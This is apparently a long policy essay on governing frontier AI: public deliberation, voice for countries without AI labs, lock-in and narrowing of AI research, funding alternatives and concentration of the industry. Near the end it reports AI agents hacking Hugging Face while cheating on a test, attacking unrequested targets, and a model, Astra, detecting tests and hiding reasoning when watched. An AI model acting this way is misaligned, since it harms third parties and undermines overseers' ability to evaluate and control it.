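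The report tests the approach against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. The report's central point is that a panel like the European one could not examine each new model before a company started using it for research. The European panel took three months, which is about as long as the longest waiting period Amodei suggested for legislation and more than six times Anthropic's 14 days. This point doesn't depend on the scenario, which can't show that development will go that fast, or on the report's authority for facts, which is weak because it is an AI-written draft.

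People can deliberate once about what should trigger a limit, and an agency can then apply that rule to each new model. The ASU report concludes that responsible innovation is "insufficient alone" rather than obsolete. It proposes building responsibility into the infrastructure, for example with licences for large training runs and automatic shutdown when a model exceeds set limits. The public could debate these measures in advance, but would still have to anticipate the right dangers.

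AI may also speed up consultation. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) summarises 50 cases that the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examined. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool cut the time needed to analyse consultation responses by about half. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a national discussion on Polis. The brief warns that biased data can distort the results and that governments may come to depend on closed commercial systems, which could well belong to a company whose research the public is discussing. Faster analysis also doesn't reduce the time people need to think about the issues.

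A waiting period would give the public time to deliberate, but someone has to impose it first, and no rule yet limits what companies build while a panel discusses it. An elected government could start with a short wait under its ordinary powers and consult people about whether to extend it. The objection that deliberation is too slow is therefore a good reason not to require it before every limit, but not a reason to leave the public out of decisions about lasting ones.

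### Countries without frontier developers

All of these polls surveyed Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. But when the US government rejects a limit, or designs one to protect American companies, the decision affects everyone. In a Daily Maverick column on consent, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who complained that about six people were determining the future of eight billion without asking them. Sidley wants a vote but admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

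Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on development in Africa, makes a more practical argument in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*. Most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models but don't produce any, yet they may suffer more than their share of fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and automated decisions based on foreign data. Many also lack the experts and computing resources to respond. The UN's panel of AI experts gave a similar warning in its first report, in July 2026. According to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*, the panel found that many developing countries were in effect excluded, and that the concentration of AI development in a few countries and companies threatened democracy and human rights.

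Ohemeng-Boamah wants these countries to use UN forums to press for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, common safety tests, independent evaluators with real access to the models, and a formal voice for countries that host no frontier laboratory. Some of the structure for this already exists in the UN panel, which has 40 members from different regions. The panel can advise, but it can't vote on limits.

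If countries voted on limits, they would first have to agree on how to weight the votes. Giving each country one vote would treat governments equally, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would treat people more equally, but it would give much power to governments that don't let their citizens vote freely. The United States and China would probably reject any system in which other countries could outvote them, and they host most of the research a limit would have to cover.

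It may be more realistic for the countries with frontier developers to negotiate the technical rules while the rest have a guaranteed say on which outcomes are intolerable, a narrower question that requires no expertise in training models. Excluded countries also have some leverage. Ohemeng-Boamah suggests that governments make access to sensitive markets and public contracts depend on independent evaluations and working emergency controls. A company could ignore one small country that did this, but the African Union's members, with about 1.5 billion people between them, would be harder to ignore. Most of those people bring in little revenue for AI companies, however, so even a united bloc might have less influence than expected for its size.

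## Keeping several research directions alive within the limits

A limit can permit a research direction that nobody funds. Any kind of AI needs money, computing power and people who know the methods, and if all of these go to one direction, nobody can pursue the other permitted ones. A country that wanted to switch ten years later would find few trained researchers, little software and no product to buy. The economics of technology gives several reasons to expect companies, and often governments, to support too few directions.

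### How an early lead grows

Some technologies improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more of its neighbours use the same one. In AI, a widely used design attracts data, software, specialised chips and engineers, which all make it better. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that under increasing returns, chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the most efficient.

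In a simple version of his model, research teams arrive in random order and choose between general agents and narrow tools. Half of them prefer each. A team gets 10 points for working on its favourite, plus one point for every earlier team that chose the same direction. If A teams have already chosen agents and T teams have chosen tools, a team that prefers tools compares

tools: 10 + T  with  agents: A

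and chooses agents once A − T is greater than 10. From then on, both kinds of team choose agents and the lead can only grow. A run of early arrivals who happened to like agents could settle the matter. Every team has chosen sensibly, yet tools might have served everyone better in the end. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already found that perfectly rational individual choices can add up to an inefficient result.

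The model also shows why timing matters to a funder. When agents lead by 11, a grant worth slightly more than one point will bring the next tool-loving team back to tools, but when they lead by 100, the grant must be worth more than 90 points. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in.

A large lead doesn't prove that the leading technology is inferior. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that even for the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example of lock-in, the evidence for a better rival was weak. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, may lead AI research mainly because it works, but luck helped too. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) recounts that its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s and became practical only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics chips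 developed for video games. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that the current way of building frontier AI has a significant first-mover advantage in expertise and capital, and that the company's researchers know of no alternative, mature or early-stage, that comes close to competing. Google has invested heavily in the current approach, so its researchers are not neutral judges of the alternatives, but their description matches what Arthur's model predicts.

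### Why firms leave the alternatives to others

Increasing returns keep a leading technology ahead. Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) explains why few people prepare a replacement even when they can see that society may need one. In his model, as Klinger and colleagues summarise it, researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology rather than preserve a second-best alternative, even when society would gain from preserving it.

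An inventor captures only part of an alternative technology's future value. Suppose a project on today's technology would earn a firm $10 million. A project on an alternative would be worth $30 million to society in ten years if today's technology disappoints, which has a 50% chance, so its expected value is $15 million. But there is an 80% chance that by then someone else will have improved on the firm's design and taken the market. The firm can expect only a fifth of the $15 million, or $3 million, so it works on today's technology. Accounting for interest would make the alternative even less attractive to the firm.

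Competition makes this worse. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus in which firms race towards discoveries that bring early rewards and neglect research with larger benefits later. In AI, much of the reward goes to whoever has the best single model. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) observes that having the best model brings press coverage, investment, talent and customers, so a company that explores another approach gives up both money and reputation.

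A binding limit could change these incentives. If companies are barred from training larger models for two years, methods that get more from less data or computation become more valuable. But a limit gives companies a reason to pursue other research directions only if it also covers the cheapest ways of continuing in the old one, such as training existing models further.

### Steering technology by its effect on workers

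In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when a society should prefer one invention to another because of its effect on workers. Suppose one invention adds $150 to the income of owners and takes $50 from workers, a total gain of $100. A second adds $20 for owners and $40 for workers, a total gain of $60. If a government can redistribute money without loss, it should choose the first and transfer $90 from owners to workers. Workers then gain $40, as they would from the second invention, and owners gain $60 instead of $20.

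If half of every dollar is lost in the transfer, the government would have to take $180 from owners to give workers $90, but the owners gained $150. Only the second invention could then leave workers $40 better off. The case for steering grows stronger as redistribution becomes less efficient.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) summarises Acemoglu's similar concern that AI developers have put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into systems that support them. Acemoglu calls some automation "so-so" because it is good enough for firms to adopt but has little effect on productivity, so workers lose their jobs with little benefit to society.

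This argument favours tools that help people over agents that replace them. But according to Korinek and Stiglitz, although steering at first becomes more useful as machines reduce the value of labour, beyond some point its benefits decline and redistribution becomes the better policy. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, an invention that made workers 20% more productive would hardly raise their wages. Effects on workers are therefore a good reason to support particular directions for now, but a weaker one if AI becomes as capable as its developers hope.

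### Whether AI research has narrowed

Klinger and colleagues first posted their study of the diversity of AI research in 2020. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020, identified those about AI, and matched authors to their institutions. They used a computer program to group words that tended to occur together into 750 topics, then discarded 193 topics as too general or too hard to interpret.

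They measured diversity in three ways. Balance shows how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Weitzman measure adds up the differences between topics regardless of how many papers each has, so a field with one giant topic and many tiny, unusual ones can still score highly. The Rao–Stirling index, which Andy Stirling helped develop, combines both ideas:

diversity = the sum, over every pair of topics, of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

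Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of the papers, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. A field split equally between two similar kinds of language model, with a distance of 0.1, scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. A field split equally between language models and logic-based theorem provers, with a distance of 0.9, scores 0.225. The second field is nine times as diverse as the first, although both are equally balanced.

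AI research became much more diverse after 2012 by the balance and Rao–Stirling measures, but its diversity stopped growing from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving private companies was less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, advertising and the hardware for deep learning, while academics did relatively more work on health, ethics and law.

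The evidence about individual organisations is weaker. Of 18 statistical estimates covering 188 organisations, 15 suggested companies were narrower than other institutions, but only five differed from zero by more than two standard errors. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT and Stanford, which collaborate closely with industry. Papers involving companies received about twice as many citations on average (26.5 against 13.6), so companies may influence the field more than their number of papers suggests. Klinger and colleagues warn that some diversity could exist only because academics lack the skills or equipment for newer methods.

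Their data stop more than two years before ChatGPT. Several later studies find narrowing, though they disagree about when it began:

- Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, analysed 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Attention became more evenly spread over topics until about 2012 and then more concentrated.
- Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that computer-science papers had become more alike almost steadily since 2015. The trend began well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021.
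- Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.18 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when attention is perfectly even and approaches 1 when it is completely concentrated. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, and then rose to 0.33.

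Klinger and colleagues saw AI research broadening between 2012 and 2017, while Zhou and colleagues saw it narrowing in the same years. The two groups used different collections of papers and defined topics differently. Changes in how papers are written can also look like changes in what they study. Bekkerman and colleagues found that an apparent loss of diversity in biomedical research came largely from standard text about licences and author contributions. Computer-science papers also adopted more uniform structures over the decade, which might account for a little of their convergence.

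Researchers have also moved into AI. Lu and colleagues identified 918,862 moves between subfields by computer scientists, 54% of them into AI. The people who moved tended to be mid-career and fairly well established, so other fields lost researchers who could have trained the next generation.

Language models quickly became a major topic in AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 did, or about 19% of all papers at those conferences. Reinforcement learning and graph neural networks also kept growing, so a direction can lose share without losing researchers.

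Estimates of how much large language models dominate language research depend on how papers are counted. *LLLMs* (2025) found that by late 2024, 75% of the papers in its collection from ACL, a leading language-research conference, were related to these models. Khanbayov and Kurban gave the label "large language models" to only 447 of 4,547 ACL papers in 2025, or 10%. The figures differ mostly because the first counts papers that involve these models, while the second counts only papers that have them as the main labelled topic. *LLLMs* also found that about a third of papers on language models discussed the models' limitations, so not all researchers who work on the dominant technology promote it.

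All these studies count papers, but frontier companies keep much of their work secret and spend most of their money on things other than publishing. They establish fairly well that published AI research has become more concentrated since 2017, but they do not show that the neglected directions would have succeeded.

### What a second direction is worth

Nobody needs to know which direction is best to see the value of supporting more than one. Suppose direction 1 has a 60% chance of proving acceptable, meaning that it works and people are willing to live with it, and direction 2 has a 40% chance. If society funds only direction 1, it has a 40% chance of ending up with no acceptable option. If it funds both fully and their chances are independent, that happens only when both fail:

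(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24

The second direction reduces the risk from 40% to 24%, even though it is less promising. But this assumes that society pays for two full programmes and that the failure of one does not change the other's chance of failing.

Directions often share a weakness. Agents and non-agentic science systems may both depend on neural networks that nobody can fully understand, and if that turns out to be what makes them unacceptable, both fail together. With a correlation of r between the two outcomes, the chance that both fail becomes

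0.24 × (1 + r)

At a correlation of one third, the risk that both directions fail is 32%. The highest correlation these two probabilities allow is two thirds. Direction 2 then succeeds only when direction 1 does, so the risk is back to 40%. A negative correlation would reduce the risk more than independence does. This could happen if one direction did best when chips stayed cheap and the other did best when they became scarce.

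Splitting a fixed budget also reduces the benefit, because each direction gets less money and is less likely to succeed. The table shows several invented cases.

| How society spends the money | Chances of success | Correlation | No acceptable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on direction 1 | 60% | – | 40% |
| Two full budgets | 60% and 40% | 0 | 24% |
| Two full budgets | 60% and 40% | 1/3 | 32% |
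| One budget, split equally, mild loss | 45% and 30% | 0 | 38.5% |
| One budget, split equally, mild loss | 45% and 30% | 1/3 | 46% |
| One budget, split equally, severe loss | 30% and 20% | 0 | 56% |
| One budget, nine tenths on direction 1 | 58% and 15% | 0 | 36% |

An equal split helps only if each direction keeps at least 73% of its original chance of success on half the money. If the directions are even moderately correlated, a mild loss from splitting makes the portfolio worse than spending the whole budget on direction 1. The last row does better because the first tenth of a budget often buys more progress in a neglected field than the last tenth does in a crowded one.

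A funder should look for directions that would fail for different reasons, and give each enough to stay usable. Klinger and colleagues suggest measuring the "minimum viable threshold" below which a research topic cannot sustain itself. It is better to give two directions all the funding they need to survive than to give ten directions half of what they need.

### Ways to pay for alternatives

Public computing is the most obvious tool, because many academics cannot afford to test ideas at a useful scale. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that as papers on a topic mentioned computing resources more often, a smaller share of them came from purely academic teams. Academics moved towards cheaper research and towards studying models that companies had already trained. In January 2024, the United States began piloting a National AI Research Resource, which offers academics computing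 power, data and models, partly donated by companies. Britain opened the public supercomputer Isambard-AI in 2025, with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the machine could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 53 days. This would require the whole machine, which hundreds of research groups share.

Free computing favors research directions that need many chips. It does little for someone working on symbolic logic, who may mainly need to hire two colleagues for five years.

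Grants can pay for those colleagues. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that purely academic teams produced more unusual papers than teams involving industry, though those papers received fewer citations. A funder who judges success by early citations would tend to reject the novel work that the grants should support. Established mid-career researchers are especially likely to move into AI, so long grants that let them continue their earlier work might preserve more expertise than another round of scholarships.

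Klinger and colleagues point out that applicants know much more than officials about whether their research is good or really different. Statistical forecasts help only a little. Khanbayov and Kurban used data up to 2021 to build an early-warning test for topics about to surge, then checked it against what happened from 2023 to 2025. The test flagged 63% of the topics that surged, but only 27% of the topics it flagged did surge, which is twice the rate random choice would have achieved.

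Peer review can also narrow research unintentionally. Several AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the rest. Under the strongest version, the five would do roughly a third of the reviewing instead of a twentieth. Because each preferred papers similar to their own, accepted papers clustered around the topics they favored. The model is deliberately simple and its settings are hand-picked, so it shows only that the effect is possible. A funder could guard against this effect by choosing reviewers independently of how much they publish.

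Prizes let a funder specify a result and leave the method open. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course. No vehicle finished that year, but five did the next. Most AI contests, however, use benchmarks, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports the criticism that these favour deep learning, because developers can reliably raise its scores by making models larger. A more open prize would reward success where data are scarce, or require a method that an outside engineer could check. Prizes also pay only at the end, so poorer teams need grants to enter.

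Governments can support alternative approaches by buying them. A health service could buy diagnostic tools from two suppliers that use different methods, and specify how accurate and easy to check the tools must be without saying how they should work. But procurement can also entrench one approach. Klinger and colleagues cite nuclear power, where early military demand helped establish a reactor design less suited to civilian use. They also describe an incentive problem, in which officials who want quick economic results tend to prefer whichever technology is already ahead.

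Taxes can influence private spending, which matters because public research budgets are small compared with those of the largest technology companies. Klinger and colleagues call this the scale problem. They suggest penalties for algorithmic failures, environmental costs and heavy use of personal data, which would make other methods more attractive without naming any. If an industry spent $10 billion on training, a 1% levy would also raise $100 million for alternatives. Lu and colleagues similarly want institutions to tax concentration instead of exploration. Arthur's warning still applies, because a tax too small to overcome the leader's advantage would raise revenue without changing the direction of research.

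### What to favour

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that societies should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them eventually arrive. A vaccine platform that exists before an engineered virus appears can save many more lives than one that comes two years after the virus.

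Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 by separating three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as a monitor for an AI agent, make a risky system less dangerous. Defensive technologies protect people from the system's effects. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, so they most directly create another research direction.

Applying the principle requires predicting which category an invention belongs to, and many inventions fit more than one. An AI system that finds security flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. In 2026, the idea had some influence on company policy, but there was no general budget for it or agreed list of technologies. Anthropic's 14-day rule, which exempts safety and security research, is a small example of that influence.

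Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, advocates a more decentralised version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he introduced in a November 2023 essay. He wants rapid progress in technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving a central authority more power, including protection from epidemics, secure software and better ways to judge information. Decentralised defences would be useful whichever company or government turned out to be untrustworthy, but they might not stop a superintelligent system. In January 2025, Buterin discussed temporarily reducing the computing power available worldwide as a possible emergency measure. d/acc can therefore complement a limit, but Buterin does not treat it as a complete replacement for one.

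Some technologies of this kind were in use by 2026. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, describe cryptographic methods that let people prove their age without revealing anything else, pilot projects for digital credentials in Europe, and a standard for recording how an image was created or edited. They also complain that the institutions society needs to use AI safely receive only a tiny fraction of what companies spend on making it more capable. Their main proposal, large and coordinated public programmes, is somewhat at odds with Buterin's preference for decentralisation.

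In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design for a non-agentic science system. A world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. When the evidence was not enough to choose between theories, the system would keep several, which should make it less overconfident.

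A Scientist AI could help scientists directly or check an agent's actions. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and a separate program would block the action if that chance were above a set limit, such as one in 10,000. This check works only if the estimates are reliable in unfamiliar situations, where errors are hardest to detect. A user might also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out that action.

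Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million in initial funding. In 2026, this was still a research programme, while companies were already selling general agents. Comparing the two directions fairly would require much more money for Scientist AI.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, explored a broader direction in its Tool AI scenario. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and described a future in which powerful, controllable systems with little autonomy provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. They also wrote a companion scenario about d/acc, with Buterin among the contributors. Both scenarios are meant to make a possible future concrete enough to discuss, and neither is evidence that it is likely.

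Nearly all the experts interviewed for the Tool AI scenario preferred such a future, at least in the near term. When a reader pointed out that only one of 39 respondents to his own online survey had supported banning AI agents, the institute replied that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution. They liked it because society could still develop AGI later, when it was better prepared. This makes tool AI attractive to people who disagree about the long term, but it also means their support might not last.

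Tools also face commercial pressure. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that they tend to become agents, because a system that can act saves its user time and can choose what to learn from. Developments in 2026 fit his argument better than the scenario. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* endorsed controllable tools in March, but OpenAI named an automated AI researcher as a core goal in June. Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning test flagged agentic AI among the topics to watch until 2028.

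Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want the field to give up the idea of a single goal. They argue that because AGI has no agreed definition, the term creates an illusion of consensus about what the field is trying to achieve. Vague goals also make bad science easier, because almost any impressive result can count as progress. And a definition that sounds technical can hide a value judgement, such as OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work.

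Two of their other points concern lock-in. A "goal lottery" is their term for researchers adopting a goal because of luck or incentives, without good scientific or social reasons. This held deep learning back for decades, while industry invested in expert systems. They use "generality debt" to mean relying on a system's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a general model still has to decide which errors it cannot tolerate, and may discover too late that nobody designed the model to avoid them.

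Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting specific goals, pursuing several approaches to each, and involving a wider range of people in choosing the goals. Supporters of AGI can reply that general models have often beaten specialised systems at their own tasks, and that one model can serve thousands of uses that no committee would have listed. That is a good argument for continuing to fund general models, but a much weaker one for judging all AI research by how close it brings the field to AGI, the practice Blili-Hamelin and colleagues most oppose. Frontier AI companies' stated goals in 2026 suggest that this criticism had changed little at those companies.

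### The loss of scale

Frontier models are expensive, and some abilities may appear only in very large ones. If a government takes researchers and chips from the leading direction, it may get several mediocre programmes instead of one good one. In the portfolio example, an equal split with a severe loss raises the risk of having no acceptable option from 40% to 56%.

Early research in a new direction rarely needs half the budget. A funder could spend 1% on each of ten ideas and keep 90% for the leading direction and for expanding whatever works. If each idea independently has a 10% chance of producing a promising result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. However, a small trial may make a good idea look bad. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, had little practical use for decades, until computers became fast enough. A funder who cancelled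 every project that had not succeeded within five years would have cancelled it. Funders therefore have to spend some of the money on work with no early results, and some of that spending will be wasted.

Lu and colleagues consider whether concentration may be efficient, as when scientists agree on a theory and work out its details. They reply that a field can pursue its leading approach while preserving the variety that might produce a successor. They find that each AI breakthrough since 2012 brought a burst of new ideas and then a decline, which was steeper after the transformer than after the previous breakthrough. However, they count any noun that becomes established in paper abstracts as an idea, and they admit that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion. Their data make it plausible, but do not prove, that concentration uses up the ideas needed for later breakthroughs.

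Limits also reduce how much progress a company gives up by supporting an alternative research direction, because a company that may not exceed a threshold gains less from putting all its money into a larger model. If its rivals must obey the same threshold, it also has less reason to fear that they will overtake it while it explores the alternative.

### Funding without picking a winner

If officials fund Scientist AI but not another proposal, they are choosing a direction, at least in part. They are also doing so if they tax some methods and not others. If they leave everything to companies, the companies choose instead. A public funder can still avoid making a single choice that nobody can easily reverse.

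One way to keep several research directions alive is to set rules about how funding is spread among them instead of selecting a goal. A legislature might require that no direction receive more than half of a public research budget and that at least three others receive a tenth each. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a separate direction, and applicants would have an incentive to describe ordinary language-model research as something new. A distance measure like the one in the Rao–Stirling index could help officials notice this, but researchers can change their vocabulary faster than their methods, so independent experts would need to look at what the projects do.

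Several funders with different priorities are harder to mislead than one. A health ministry, a defence agency and a private foundation would make different mistakes, and a researcher rejected by one can apply to another. Countries can also add variety because they have different strengths. Zhou and colleagues found that the United States published on a wide range of AI topics, while China was strongest in computer vision and classical statistical methods, and Japan in robotics. Countries also tended to develop new specialities close to their existing ones, so a country that wants a distinctive direction will probably do better by building on what its researchers already know than by copying the frontier companies.

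Lotteries can help with the remaining choices. Reviewers reject proposals that are clearly unsound or would break the limits, and draw winners at random from the rest. This suits a field in which even a tested forecast is wrong about three quarters of the topics it flags, and it prevents reviewers from always favouring the fashionable option. Lotteries work less well for large projects, since few legislatures would award a billion-dollar supercomputer by chance. For those projects, officials have to decide, publish their reasons and set a date to reconsider the decision before the project becomes too large to stop.

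## Making limits hold when a few companies control the frontier

A threshold or a funding rule binds a company only if an outsider can find out what it is doing and, if necessary, make it stop. In 2026, a few companies owned most of the computers used for frontier AI and held most of the evidence about it. Inspectors therefore have few places to visit, but each company has a lot of influence over its own inspection.

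### How concentrated frontier AI is

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of their computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the computing power and China had 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. Companies also built nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

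Even fewer companies work at the frontier. Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated it and that the others would find it hard to catch up. This is one commentator's view, and Google, Meta and xAI are still trying to do so.

Newcomers face high costs. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Daily research has become expensive too. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Over 250 working days, that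 comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person, respectively. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but hardly any university could offer its researchers that much AI use.

The organisations that check these companies are much smaller. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit but less than a tenth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

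Nobody outside the companies can measure how much of their research stays unpublished. For example, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system in the summer of 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI's log-perplexity scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became public only in November 2026, years after the models did.

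### How concentration obstructs public limits

The companies hold the evidence that a regulator needs, and they also propose the measures. Rodriguez points out that each company sets its own danger thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds at any time. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company can file one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice.

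Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy in 2024, and 15 described companies influencing policy by setting its agenda. Capture can happen without bribery, because an official who has only one company's data will tend to ask the questions that those data can answer.

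Each company also fears falling behind if it complies and its competitors don't. The table illustrates this with two hypothetical companies that each choose between slowing down and racing. It gives one company's score for each outcome, using invented numbers.

| Its own choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8 | 2 |
| Race | 10 | 5 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together, but each does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. A penalty of 4 for racing changes the second row to 6 and 1, which makes slowing down the better choice in both columns. With a penalty of only 2.5, the row becomes 7.5 and 2.5. Each company then does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. A modest penalty can therefore be enough, as long as each company can check what the other is doing.

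Rodriguez explains why a company that pauses alone may lose more ground in the future. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If AI could do all of a rival's research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time. Investors also make pausing harder. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap between its 14-day trial and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends partly to investors' demand for new models.

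Governments depend on the companies they would have to restrain. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Leaders also see frontier AI as a source of national power. Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". At the end of September, his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

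Finally, rules written for large firms may entrench them. If a reporting duty costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 10%. The EU's data-protection law had a similar effect after it came into force in 2018. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the following week, and that the market became about 17% more concentrated because the largest suppliers, especially Google, lost least.

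A rule that exempts small firms largely avoids this problem and can even narrow the leaders' advantage. SB 53, for example, exempts small firms from its heaviest duties. The danger is greater when the leading companies write the tests that every later entrant must pass, since they will know how to pass them.

### The record of voluntary restraint

Companies could avoid much of this trouble by restraining themselves, and they have repeatedly promised to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026, reasoning that pausing alone would achieve little if competitors continued.

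OpenAI had already changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, as Rodriguez recounts. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce the change and first judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if several companies have such clauses, a release by the least careful one can allow all the others to relax their requirements.

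Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested whether a company would voluntarily restrain itself under pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training, brought it back with restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks. On 7 August, it moved its new model, Astra, into more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities.

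The Next Web reports that in the following week, the share of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power and that the total fell by only about 2%. For a limit meant to leave other directions open, this is partly good news, because the chips stayed in use for permitted work. But they went to other OpenAI models, and a restriction on one model will not slow a company much if its next-best model can do similar research.

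OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks. Rodriguez gives the company credit for this expensive decision, but adds that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers said they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause produced more evidence, but OpenAI alone decided what to do with it.

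Some leaders of frontier companies wanted outside rules. Pachocki signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to pace AI development. In September he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments or international bodies could enforce shared standards.

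Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and in the Hugging Face attack, agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In his forecast, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models offer plenty to study, so he now thought an extra year or two would be useful.

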